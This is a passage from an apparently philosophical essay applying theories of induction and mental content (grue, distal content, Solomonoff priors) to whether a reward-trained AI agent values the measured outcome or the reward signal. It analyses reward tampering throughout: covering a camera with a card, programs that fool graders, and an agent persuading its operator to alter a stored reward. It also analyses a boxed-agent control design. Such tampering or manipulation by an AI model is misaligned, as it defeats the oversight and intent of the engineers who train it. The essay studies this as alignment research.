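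Lewis also used naturalness to decide what a creature believes and wants when its behaviour fits several answers. An interpreter should say that someone wants a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday. Deciding what a trained network wants is a similar problem. Naturalness gives a reason to say that a trash-collecting robot wants trash put away, and not that it wants trash put away until 2040. It helps much less in deciding whether the robot wants trash put away or wants reward. If the reward signal is a voltage, it has a fairly short definition in terms of charge, while "the trash is in the bin" has an enormously long one, so Lewis's ranking, read literally, favours the signal. The signal's advantage is smaller if it is a score in a computer's memory, since memory chips can store the same score in physically very different ways.

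An older worry applies to both Quine and Lewis. Norton (2004) writes in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that anyone who bases induction on natural kinds has to supply a workable account of them, which is hazardous.

### Facts that break the symmetry

Norton thinks that the symmetry between green and grue matters less than people have supposed. Either some other fact breaks the symmetry, or the two descriptions are probably two ways of stating the same facts. In his example, every length doubles overnight, every process takes twice as long and every mass halves. Gravity aside, no measurement could reveal the change. He concludes that "everything doubled" and "nothing happened" describe the same world in different units, as measurements in inches and centimetres do. Translating the whole of science into grue-like terms would be harmless in the same way if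 no further fact distinguished the two versions.

For ordinary emeralds, some facts bear on green and grue differently. Gems of the same type generally share physical properties, including colour, but show no such constancy in grue-like properties. Norton holds that this licenses the inference to green. Knowing this fact takes further inductions in gemology and chemistry, he says, each resting on its own facts, and he denies that a universal rule underlies them all.

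Facts also break the symmetry between the box and the camera, but they support the camera hypothesis, which the engineers hope the agent will never adopt. Cameras transmit whatever is in front of them, and computers act on the numbers they receive. These facts are the counterpart of Norton's fact about gems, which supports the hypothesis about emeralds that everyone wanted to keep.

That point concerns what the agent should predict. Turner's robot could predict that its reward follows the button and still prefer to put away trash.

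### Jackson's condition when every case was measured

Frank Jackson's "Grue" (1975) puts the restriction on the sample instead of the predicate. Roughly, you may project a property from a sample only if the things in it would still have had that property if they had not been sampled. The emeralds recorded in the notebook would still have been green if nobody had examined them. They would not have been grue, since an unexamined green emerald isn't grue. Jackson also describes a world in which emeralds are naturally blue and turn green as soon as anyone shines a light on them. In that world, a notebook that records only green emeralds gives no reason to expect the unexamined ones to be green.

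Critics have called the condition circular, because knowing that the examined emeralds would have been green even if nobody had examined them seems to require knowing something about the colour of unexamined emeralds, which is what you were trying to find out. Thorn and Schurz like the condition but point out that it can't be enough by itself. The people in your sample would still have fitted their exact descriptions if you had never met them, so the predicate "fits one of these descriptions or is seven feet tall" meets the condition.

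The condition's implications for reward depend on what one projects. Suppose a language model has written a thousand programs in training, and that every program works and got a score of 1 from an automated grader. One option is to project properties of the programs themselves. If nobody had graded the programs, they would still have worked but would have had no score, so "works" passes the condition and "scored 1" fails it, as "grue" did. This looks like a principled reason to say that what the rewarded programs had in common was that they worked.

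It soon fails, because an ungraded program may still be one that the grader would give a 1, so that property passes as well. Programs that fool the grader also have this property.

The claim "the score shows whether the program works" would not have held of these thousand cases if the grader had been faulty, because a faulty grader might have failed working programs. The claim "the score is whatever the grader puts out" would still have held. So Jackson's condition rules out projecting the distal model to predict scores when the grader is faulty, but allows projecting the proximal one.

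One application is about which feature of past successes can carry over to work that nobody grades, and the measured quantity does reasonably well there. The other is about what the reward will be when measurement goes wrong, which is the question a learner faces when it plans by predicting its reward. The circularity returns in either case, because a learner that already knows what score a faulty grader would have given it has nothing left to learn about which model is true.

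### When odd properties can be projected

Thorn and Schurz combine parts of these answers. They give two conditions under which projection is reliable. First, the sampling must be random, so that every possible sample of a given size is equally likely. Second, choosing the sample must not change the things in the domain, except for which of them are in the sample. They call this second condition domain stability. It applies to intrinsic properties, which depend only on what a thing and its parts are like, not on its relations to anything else. Being green counts as intrinsic, but being grue does not.

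They simulated the difference by drawing random samples of 100 objects from a domain of 10,000, taking a million samples for each possible frequency of a property G. The average gap between the frequency of G in the sample and in the whole domain never exceeded 0.04. They then defined a grue-like property G*, which an object has if it is G and in the sample, or not G and outside it. When every object in the domain is G, every object in the sample is G* but only 1% of the domain is, so the gap is 0.99.

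Any property can be projected, however oddly it groups things, as long as the choice of sample makes no difference to which things have it. In the simulation, the objects that were G were picked at random, so they had nothing in common, and projection still worked.

Natural properties do help when data are scarce. In another simulation, Thorn and Schurz scattered a million objects around eight prototypes in a space of four measurable qualities. They sorted the objects into eight categories in two ways, by cutting the space into equal slices and by grouping similar objects from the sample. The groups of similar objects gave slightly more accurate projections from small samples, but the advantage faded as the samples grew. The agent with the temperature sensor already has enough readings, so this advantage would do little to help it.

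Both conditions matter for reward. If training drew its cases at random from all the situations the agent will meet, it would probably include some distinguishing cases. Suppose the sensor misreads the room in one situation in a hundred. The chance that a thousand random cases all miss those situations is about 1 in 23,000. If the sensor goes wrong only once in a million, the thousand cases will very likely all be normal, but then "reward equals the room's temperature" is true of nearly every situation and projecting it does little harm. Projecting it can do more harm when the engineers train only with working sensors, because the sample is then unrepresentative in the one respect that matters. The same is true when the agent can hold the lighter itself, because it can then make a rare exception in the training data as common as it likes.

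Random sampling wouldn't settle everything either. Thorn and Schurz discuss a device, from a paper by Eric Johannesson, that computes an unknown function. As with the whole-number functions of Ebtekar and colleagues, many candidates match its outputs on every input you have tried, even if you picked a thousand inputs at random. Thorn and Schurz conclude that a perfect fit doesn't make a function projectible unless you already have justified expectations about what such a device is likely to compute. A reward function is much like this device, so on their account the learner still has to rely on its prior.

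Thorn and Schurz also give an example in which a learner detects one property directly and infers the other. Tamara has a sensor that detects whether things are grue. She doesn't know the date, so she can't tell whether the emeralds in front of her are green or blue, but she finds that they are all grue. Then someone tells her that the time is exactly t, and she works out that she examined them all before t and that they must be green. Thorn and Schurz hold that she should still project "green". They are arguing against a rule by Wolfgang Freitag, which would stop her because her evidence for "green" depends on knowing that her sample came before t. If they are right, the order in which a learner comes to know two properties doesn't decide which it should project, so an agent isn't bound to take its reward to be about the signal just because it receives the signal directly and can only infer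 the measured quantity. An agent that knows the box only through a camera may still have good reason to form its goals around the box, but it needs some further fact to justify this, as the constancy of gem colours justifies projecting "green" for Tamara.

### Features that people cannot see

Grue is at least easy to understand. Buckner argues that neural networks raise a "deeper riddle", because they project some features that people can't perceive. His evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a famous case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, and a network labelled the altered image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

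Researchers at first assumed that such networks had learned random noise in their training images. Buckner describes experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that count against this. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, ordinary photographs well. Networks trained on images without the imperceptible features were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The features therefore carry real information about what is in a picture. They are as alien to us as grue, but they keep working on new cases, whereas grue would fail in 2041. Quine's story about our ancestors explains why we don't use these features, but it gives no reason to expect networks to avoid them.

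Buckner warns that something can predict well without being a real feature of the object. He adds a third category, the artifact, which the measurement process produces but which can still be informative. You can work out from a lens flare where the light was, though there was no flare in the scene. Flickering light in one forest on Buckner's cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

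A reward signal is informative in the same way. One of Buckner's tests for artifacts is to intervene and see what changes. If he had taken medicine for the migraine, nothing about the forest would have changed. Likewise, putting a card in front of the camera changes the seen number but not the box, so by this test the seen number is the artifact. His other main test is to see whether networks of different designs find the same feature, because an artifact of one method is less likely to turn up in all of them. A shared feature is weaker evidence when the networks share their reward data, since they might all learn to pursue the signal. Adversarial examples made for one network also often fool others, even into giving the same wrong label, so different networks can give the same answer where people would give another.

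Buckner adds that what counts as an artifact depends on what one wants. Photographers usually try to avoid lens flares, but J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them into his first *Star Trek* film. Engineers who want a better world will treat the camera's number as a by-product of measurement. An agent that wants reward can run the same test with the card, get the same result, and treat the number on the box as irrelevant.

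## The frog and the fly: which link in a causal chain a state is about

When a fly passes a frog, light from the fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, cells in its brain respond, and the frog darts out its tongue. Most people would say that the brain state is about the fly. But the light and the retinal pattern also caused the state, and they were present every time a fly was. The problem of distal content is to explain what makes the state about the fly rather than one of these nearer causes. Cohen took the words "distal" and "proximal" from this problem. It arises for people too. When you see a chair across a room, your visual state is about the chair, not your retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that you wouldn't try to walk over and sit on the chair if your visual state were about your retina.

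A state can't be about everything that can cause it, because then nobody could ever misperceive anything. Suppose some crumpled paper blows down the street and you take it for a cat. If your state were about everything that can cause it, it would be about cats or crumpled paper, and you would have made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory makes the state about "cats or crumpled paper" when it should be about cats alone.

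### Why correlations are not enough

Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines eight theories that use only probabilities to choose which of a state's causes it is about, along with 240 combinations of them. Some avoid making the state about an unwanted disjunction of causes, and some avoid making it about what happens at the retina, but none can do both.

One theory holds that a state is about whatever the state makes most probable. Suppose the frog's state occurs 100 times, 90 times because of a fly and 10 times because of a pellet that an experimenter threw. Given the state, the probability of a fly is 0.9, but the probability of a fly or a pellet is 1. Adding an alternative with "or" never lowers the probability, so the theory can't single out the fly as what the state is about.

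Another theory holds that a state is about whatever makes the state most probable. This can exclude the pellets, if they set off the state less reliably than flies do, but it favours the retina. Suppose a fly produces the right retinal pattern 90% of the time, the pattern produces the state 95% of the time, and the state occurs 1% of the time without the pattern. Then

P(state | fly) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856

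which is less than the 0.95 for the pattern. If the fly affects the state only through the retina, its figure is an average of the figures with and without the pattern, so it can never beat the pattern's.

### Magnetic bacteria and several routes

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), the philosopher Fred Dretske turned to biological function for what was missing. He suggested that a state is about what it has the function of indicating. In one of his examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring it. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. But a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, so a state can be mistaken about what it has the function of indicating.

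Dretske's example is ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them respond to magnetic north and steer them down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet can steer them up into oxygen-rich water instead, which kills them. One could say that the bacteria's magnets are then wrong about where the oxygen is, or equally that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they do correctly. Natural selection fits both readings, because the magnets helped earlier bacteria avoid oxygen by following the field. Dretske concluded that a creature with only one way of detecting something has no clear capacity to get it wrong.

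He thought that a creature with several ways of detecting something was better placed to represent the thing itself. Garson illustrates the argument in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either one puts the rat in the same internal state. On this argument, the state is about the snake, because the snake is what these occasions have in common. It isn't about the snake-shaped image on the retina or the sound of the rattle, because each can produce the state without the other.

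They also have in common that each involved a snake-shaped image or a rattle. Dretske anticipated this objection and replied that some creatures can learn new signs. "Rattlesnake" stays correct as the rat learns them, but the list "image or rattle" becomes incomplete once the rat learns to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, and any expanded list becomes incomplete once it learns another sign.

Barry Loewer replied in 1987 that learning stops when the animal dies, so the list of signs it has learned is then complete. Dretske could appeal to signs the rat might have learned, but Loewer wasn't sure this would work. Requiring learning also seems too strict, because innate perception could then never be mistaken. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to be about something, though he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

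Garson defends the 1986 answer. He argues that the rat has a mechanism for responding to whatever signs it comes to associate with snakes, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to a particular list of signs. This argument excludes every fixed list, but it doesn't exclude "a sign the rat has learned", which also describes what reaches the rat's senses and still applies when the learned signs change. Excluding that description requires explaining why rats learn these signs and not others, which involves what snakes do to rats.

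### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan asks what had to be true on the past occasions when a state helped a creature's ancestors survive. Snapping fed a frog only if there was food where it snapped, and the image on its retina provided no food, so in her view the frog's state is about frog food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this excludes the nearer causes. A frog normally can't catch a fly unless light from the fly forms an image on its retina, so past meals depended on the image too.

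Karen Neander instead looked at what sets off the mechanism that produces the state. Certain cells in a toad's brain respond to a worm and to a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, but not to food that lacks this shape and motion. Neander concluded that their activity is about a small, elongated thing moving lengthwise, not about food. She argued that it isn't about the pattern on the retina either, because the toad responds to objects by responding to retinal patterns, not the reverse.

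Peter Schulte's "Perceiving the World Outside" (2018) relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a stable property while the input to the senses changes. A toad's cells respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field (at about 29 cm away) or 32 degrees (at less than 2 cm). The object is the same each time, even though the retinal pattern differs.

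Schulte needs two further rules. The first is that a state is about its least disjunctive normal cause, which excludes a long list of retinal patterns joined by "or". The second is that if several causes remain, the state is about the most immediate one. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. Neither "red" nor "rich in potassium" is disjunctive, so by the second rule the toad's state is about the more immediate cause, "red".

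Garson argues that Schulte's rule against disjunctions is ad hoc, added just to get the right answer, and regards constancy as a special case of Dretske's several routes. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, rejects these criticisms and argues against Garson's alternative. The charge of being ad hoc matters less for a learning system, because engineers only need to know whether their system has a bias against disjunctions, not whether that bias follows from a good theory of meaning.

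### The brightest patch

In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar raises an objection that matters more for reward. Constancy helps only if nothing at the senses is common to all the cases, and something may well be.

His example is a simple visual system that classifies the brightest patch in its image as white. Suppose it views a white surface and a grey one that reflects half as much light. If the light on both fades equally, the white patch stays twice as bright as the grey one, so the system still classifies it correctly. The amount of light reaching the eye varies across these cases, but the white surface always produces the brightest patch, and being the brightest patch is a property of the image. However, if 3 units of light fall on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, the patches measure 3 and 4.5, and the system classifies the grey surface as white.

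"Brightest patch" contains no "or", so a rule against disjunctions doesn't exclude it. It depends on comparing one patch with others, but Balthazar argues that this doesn't make it less natural than a colour, because the physical causes of colour involve comparisons too. For example, an electron absorbs light of a particular energy only if that energy matches the gap between its own level and a vacant one.

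He also points out that a constancy mechanism may exist without ever being used. If a creature's ancestors always lived under the same lighting, the same pattern of light always accompanied the same colour, and their ability to cope with other lighting did nothing to separate the pattern from the colour.

### What a state means and what a creature pursues

These theories are about what a state means, and two creatures whose states mean the same thing could still pursue different things. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, separates what a state represents, how it represents it, and which parts of the representation control behaviour. A photograph of a black horse can cover a hole in the wall, but a photograph of a white cow would do just as well, because what the photograph shows doesn't affect how well it covers the hole.

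Paul Pietroski's story about the kimu makes the gap easier to see. The kimu are imaginary animals, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. Millikan accepts that on her theory the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. On Neander's theory it means red. But the kimu will go to a red flag planted among the snorf whichever theory is right.

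David Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. Applied to training by reward, this seems to imply that what the learner desires is the reward signal. Take a network that learned to write working programs because an automated grader gave them high scores. A program that fooled the grader would have strengthened the habits behind it just as much, while a working program that the grader wrongly failed would not have strengthened them. Training therefore favoured working programs as a means to high scores. In the toad's case the means was the retinal pattern, which lies nearer to the toad than the worm does, whereas here the means is the measured quantity and the end is the signal.

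However, Papineau's theory is a poor guide to what the network will do. As Turner noted about evolution, selecting for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another. The kimu, for example, went after red things rather than safety.

### Several measurements of one quantity

Dretske's argument about several routes still suggests that giving the agent a bias against disjunctions might help, if engineers also measure one quantity in several independent ways. Suppose the magic box also speaks its number aloud and displays it in raised digits. A camera, a microphone and a touch sensor each read the number, and at every step the computer takes the reward from one of the three.

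Having three instruments doesn't help rule out the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees if all three always work, because the camera's number then equals the reward even on steps when the reward came from the microphone. To refute the hypothesis, the engineers have to cover the camera some of the time and let rewards arrive through the other instruments, and then do the same with the microphone and the touch sensor. The example of the ancestors who always lived under the same lighting illustrates the same point.

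After that, a proximal model has to be a list: the camera's number, or the microphone's when the camera is covered, and so on. Suppose a list of one instrument is as probable as the distal model, and each added instrument makes the list a tenth as probable. With five instruments, the odds are 10,000 to 1 for the distal model. If tampering would bring an extra 0.1 reward per step and testing loses 0.2, as in the earlier example, an agent at even odds should test if its horizon is longer than 4 steps. At 10,000 to 1, it should test only if its horizon is longer than 20,002 steps.

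Engineers could also copy Dretske's answer from learning and keep connecting new instruments. The distal model predicts a new instrument's first reward, but a list of the old instruments doesn't. If rewards have two decimal places, there are 101 possible values, and an agent that treats them as equally likely under the list will find each new instrument's first reward 101 times as probable under the distal model. Three new instruments shift the odds toward the distal model by a factor of about a million, and this shift comes from evidence rather than from a bias against disjunctions.

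The test's result also depends on how the computer combines the three readings. Say it uses the median, the middle reading. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent puts a card with 0.9 on it in front of the camera, the readings are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The reward stays at 0.6, because the agent would have to falsify two readings at once to change the median. This refutes the camera model but not the distal model. With an average, the reward would have been 0.7, which refutes both.

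But "reward equals the median reading" is the engineers' version of the brightest patch, because it is a single fact about the instruments that held in every case rather than a list of separate routes. All the readings are also later combined into one number. In the Hear This Idea interview, one of the hosts suggested giving an AI several measures, such as GDP, life expectancy and reported life satisfaction, then remarked that they could still be summarised in a single number. An update like REINFORCE's needs such a number to multiply by. As with the "ignore this" buttons, the hypothesis that reward equals the number the learning algorithm takes in needs no additions. It contains no "or", so a bias against disjunctions doesn't count against it, and Schulte's preference for the most immediate cause would count in its favour.

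The kangaroo rat doesn't face quite the same difficulty. Roche and Sober say a state can't be about itself, because it can't cause itself. If sight and sound come together only in the rat's snake-detecting state, the snake is the only earlier link common to both. A reward is different because the agent can form beliefs about the number in the computer and plan to raise it.

New instruments don't provide evidence against this hypothesis either, once the agent knows something about its engineers. An agent that cares only about the number in the computer can expect them to connect only instruments that read the box correctly, so it can predict each new reward as well as the distal model does.

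## Simplicity priors: counting the bits of each hypothesis

"Reward equals the number the learning algorithm takes in" is a short hypothesis, and "reward equals the number on the box" looks short too. If a learner prefers simple hypotheses, the way it measures simplicity determines which of the two it favours and by how much. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of description length, proposed an ideal learner that measures simplicity in bits and turns the number of bits into a probability.

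### From program length to probability

Solomonoff's learner treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. Each program prints a string of binary digits, and the learner compares that string with what it has observed. A program of L bits gets a prior weight of 2^−L, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A 3-bit program gets 1/8 and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The probability of observing a string x is then

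P(x) = sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Having seen x, the learner gives the next digit a the probability P(xa) / P(x). A program that predicts a wrong digit drops out of the sum, while the others keep their original weights.

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it. If two hypotheses fit all the data, and we count only the shortest program for each, the odds between them stay at

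odds = 2^(difference in description length)

so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that this learner resolves many of the problems with other accounts of induction. Much of its appeal comes from a guarantee that Sterkenburg (2026) derives in a few lines in *Solomonoff induction*. Suppose a predictor loses 1 bit when it gave probability 1/2 to the digit that arrived, 2 bits when it gave 1/4, and so on. Over any sequence, Solomonoff's learner loses at most L bits more than a predictor whose program is L bits long, so it falls at most 40 bits behind one with a 40-bit program, even over a billion digits.

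This guarantee doesn't help an agent decide between the box and the camera, because it covers only the digits that actually arrive, and both models predict the same digits until something blocks the camera.

No real machine can be Solomonoff's learner; it can at best approximate Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it.

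### What a change of language costs

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program in A that prints x. The proof is simple. Someone writes an interpreter for B in A, a program that runs B's programs. With the interpreter in front of it, every B program becomes an A program. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

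The constant is the same for every x, so an interpreter of 10,000 bits hardly matters when the shortest description of something takes a billion bits. But the odds between two hypotheses may depend on a difference of only a few bits, and then the constant can determine which one the prior favors.

Suppose that in language A "all emeralds are green" takes 20 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 50. In a second language, B, the one-bit program 1 means "all emeralds are grue", and any program that starts with 0 runs the rest as an A program. B can express everything that A can, with programs at most one bit longer. But grue now takes 1 bit and green takes 21, so the odds are 2^20, or about a million to one, in favour of grue. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant large enough to cover the 49-bit difference between grue's length in A and in B. Goodman's symmetry between green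 and grue reappears in the choice of programming language, which determines which hypothesis is simpler.

Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If you fix two machines and then lengthen the sequence, the two complexities per digit converge, but if you fix the sequence first, you can then choose two machines with as large a gap between them as you like. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a simplicity bias in some language, since a code can give the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours.

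Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the learner succeeds, because the guarantee requires only that every rival hypothesis has some positive weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly notes that the learner succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of the underlying machine. This is reassuring for predicting a long sequence, because the data eventually outweigh bad initial weights. But it doesn't help when the data never bear on the question, as with the box and the camera, because the odds never move from those set by the choice of language.

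### Five bits or a hundred thousand

Suppose that someone has settled on a language anyway, and that in this language an errand-running agent's model of streets, people and machines takes a million bits. The distal model adds a 40-bit pointer to the number on the box, while the proximal model adds a 45-bit pointer to the number the camera records. The million bits are common to both and cancel, so the 5-bit difference gives odds of 2^5, or 32 to 1, in favor of the distal model.

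These lengths are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. The pointer to the camera might easily be the shorter of the two. A pointer to the number that the learning algorithm takes in could be shorter still, because a model that predicts the agent's observations must already specify how they reach the agent, and the reward arrives by much the same route.

For Cohen's chess player, by contrast, the proximal model must add a planet and a computer to the rules of chess. If this takes 100,000 extra bits, the odds for the distal model are 2^100,000, or about 10^30,103, to one. With the losses and gains from the magic box example, a gap of just 88 bits would deter an agent from testing the two models, even if it expected to take a billion steps a second for as long as the universe has existed.

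The larger gap also keeps its direction under most changes of language. If the interpreters between two ordinary languages take at most 10,000 bits, switching languages can change each description length by up to 10,000 bits and the gap by up to 20,000. The chess player's gap would still favour the distal model by at least 80,000 bits. The errand-running agent's five-bit gap could become thousands of bits in either direction.

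The chess player loses its protection if it comes to model the world for other reasons. Suppose its owners also ask it to arrange tournaments and order new boards. It now needs the planet and the computer for its work, so both models include them and the bits that describe them cancel. Nobody has to program this knowledge in, because enough observations can outweigh the extra bits. If a model that includes the planet gives each observation twice the probability that a chess-only model does, each observation offsets one bit, and 100,000 observations offset all the extra bits.

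That is Cohen's point about general agents in numerical form, but the numbers also show how abruptly the protection would end. If the agent's work requires 99,900 of the 100,000 bits, the remaining 100 still give odds of about 10^30 to one against the proximal model. The protection is practically complete until the agent knows almost everything that model requires, and then it nearly vanishes. Engineers who gradually widened an agent's tasks might therefore see no gradual change in its behaviour to warn them.

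### Does the language matter less for large problems?

Computer scientists often first respond to grue by saying that constants don't matter. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) examines this response. Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size n, and Aaronson applies the same idea to the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis. A language without words for green and blue might make every description ten times as long, or it might define the two words once and add only a fixed number of bits. Neither change would turn polynomial growth, such as n², into exponential growth, such as 2^n. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", one that matters less as learning problems become more complicated.

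This assumes that the languages have similar expressive power. To someone who has never heard of differential equations, Newton's mechanics would be a huge table of precomputed answers, as unwieldy as the ancient astronomers' epicycles. Aaronson considers this an objective gap in the person's mathematics rather than an arbitrary choice of vocabulary. He doesn't claim to have solved Goodman's riddle, and he accepts that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds.

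The choice between the box and the camera is also a small-n problem. It involves two particular hypotheses, and the gap between them needn't grow as the agent learns more about the world.

Aaronson also discusses a theorem that comes close to justifying a preference for short hypotheses. If a learner picks any hypothesis that fits m randomly drawn examples, from a class H that contains the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ that hypothesis will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

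m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|H| / δ)

where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class. There are about 2^40 hypotheses of 40 bits. For an error rate of 1% with 99% confidence, 3,234 examples are enough. Short hypotheses help because there are few of them, so a bad one is unlikely to fit by luck.

The theorem requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the examples, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. Like Thorn and Schurz's results on random sampling, it therefore gives no guarantee about an agent that starts making cards.

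### Limiting the language by what can be measured

The philosopher Luigi Scorzato thinks the usual definition of description length fails as a guide to scientific theories because it depends on the language used. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) illustrates the problem by gathering all the laws of a theory into one new symbol, Ξ, and writing the theory as Ξ = 0. This gives any theory, however absurd, a single short law.

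His solution is to restrict which quantities a theory may treat as directly measurable. He proposes that a direct measurement always gives a central value and an unbroken range of error around it. For example, a thermometer can read 20 degrees, give or take 1, but a single reading can't be "either about 20 or about 30", although a calculation from several readings might give that result.

Grue fails this condition. Suppose you examine a green emerald at almost exactly the moment t, and your clock isn't perfectly accurate. Your measurement of its colour has one small range of error, around green. In Goodman's terms, the result is "grue if it was before t, bleen if it was after", which is two separate ranges. Someone could build a detector that reports grue directly, but Scorzato argues that it would either be less precise or need new physical laws and an additional measurable quantity. Either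 way, the grue theory is no longer both as accurate and as short as the green one.

He then defines the complexity of a theory M as

C(M) = the shortest length of the assumptions of M′, over all M′ equivalent to M

Two theories are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. The second requirement rules out Ξ = 0, because in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with an unbroken range of error. The definition doesn't favour any language, since it takes the shortest version across all languages.

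If this works, it breaks the symmetry between green and grue by assuming that the world, not the theorist, determines what we can measure directly. Scorzato also adopts the working assumption that short theories are valuable. He wants to describe how scientists choose theories, and explicitly doesn't try to show that short ones are more likely to be true.

The proposal does little to help the engineers, because the camera's number is an excellent direct measurement. Suppose the box showed 0.80 a moment ago, the camera now reads 0.60, and the agent isn't sure whether a card is in the way. The camera's number has a single small range of error around 0.60. The number on the box is either about 0.60, if the view is clear, or still about 0.80, if it isn't. Under Scorzato's condition, the agent measures the camera's number directly and has to derive the box's number from it. Scorzato allows theories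 to use derived quantities, but defining them takes extra steps, so the definition that rules out grue may slightly favour the proximal model.

### Simplicity from where the learner stands

Ebtekar and colleagues stop looking for a neutral language and replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the information a learner already has. In their example, a person can pass on the text of *Hamlet* by sending the whole play, a compressed file or a short download command. If the recipient knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough, and they take 112 bits at 8 bits per character.

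Formally, they give Solomonoff's learner a second input, q, that contains everything within its reach, such as its own files and a copy of the web. A program can look things up in q, so a hypothesis is short if the learner can get to it quickly from there. If q includes an interpreter for another language, using that language costs no more than giving the interpreter's address. They then prove that, for any rival predictor p and any data x,

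loss of the learner − loss of p ≤ I(p : x, given q) + constant

where I is roughly the number of bits that having p would save in describing x, for someone who already has q. A rival can do much better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. For example, next year's sports results would help, but nobody can write a program that contains them. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can be relied on to create such information.

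The theorem assumes unlimited computing time and a particular way of scoring predictions, and it takes q as given, but it assumes nothing about how the world produces the data. It shows that no rival within reach would do much better than the learner, though the learner may still predict poorly. As an answer to Goodman, it resembles his own. He appealed to a community's past projections, while Ebtekar and colleagues appeal to whatever a learner has inherited, so a learner whose library was full of successful predictions about grue would find grue accessible.

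Like Solomonoff's original guarantee, the theorem favours neither the distal nor the proximal model. But accessibility changes the bit count. A chess player with a copy of the web can point to a description of a planet and a computer in perhaps a hundred bits, instead of spelling them out in 100,000. The odds for the distal model are still huge, but the agent has lost most of its protection even though its work doesn't yet require any knowledge of the world. A language model starts from a similar position, because its training text already describes computers, tests and graders.

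### Charging for memory instead of length

Description length can't protect an agent whose two models share a world-model, because the bits they share cancel when their lengths are compared. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a prior that penalises the memory a model uses while predicting rewards.

Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. The agent maximizes only its reward in the current episode. By the time the operator can act in the outside world, that episode's rewards are fixed, so the agent should have no reason to seek power outside the room.

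This argument fails if the agent is mistaken about what its reward is. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the agent's past rewards. An agent that held the second belief might persuade the operator to go out and start a process that later alters the number stored for the finished episode.

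To discourage that model, Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a machine that works in two phases. Between episodes it has unlimited memory. During an episode it has only ℓ cells, and its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

A harmless model may contain a detailed description of the outside world, but it can leave that world frozen until the episode ends. The harmful model must compute what the operator will do outside, and what will happen to the memory cell, before it can output the reward. It must fit this into the limited memory, along with the room. If this takes 20 more cells, a β of 1/2 makes the harmless model about a million times as probable, and a β of 1/10 makes it 10^20 times as probable. The harmless model keeps this advantage even when both models contain the same facts, because the penalty applies to what a model must keep track of during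 the episode.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its reward doesn't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. Their Space Requirements Assumption holds that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during episodes than a perfectly accurate model of the world. They prove that the agent's leading model eventually becomes accurate, and that with a small enough β it will probably end up using no more memory than the perfectly accurate model. Under the assumption, such a model must be benign, so the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

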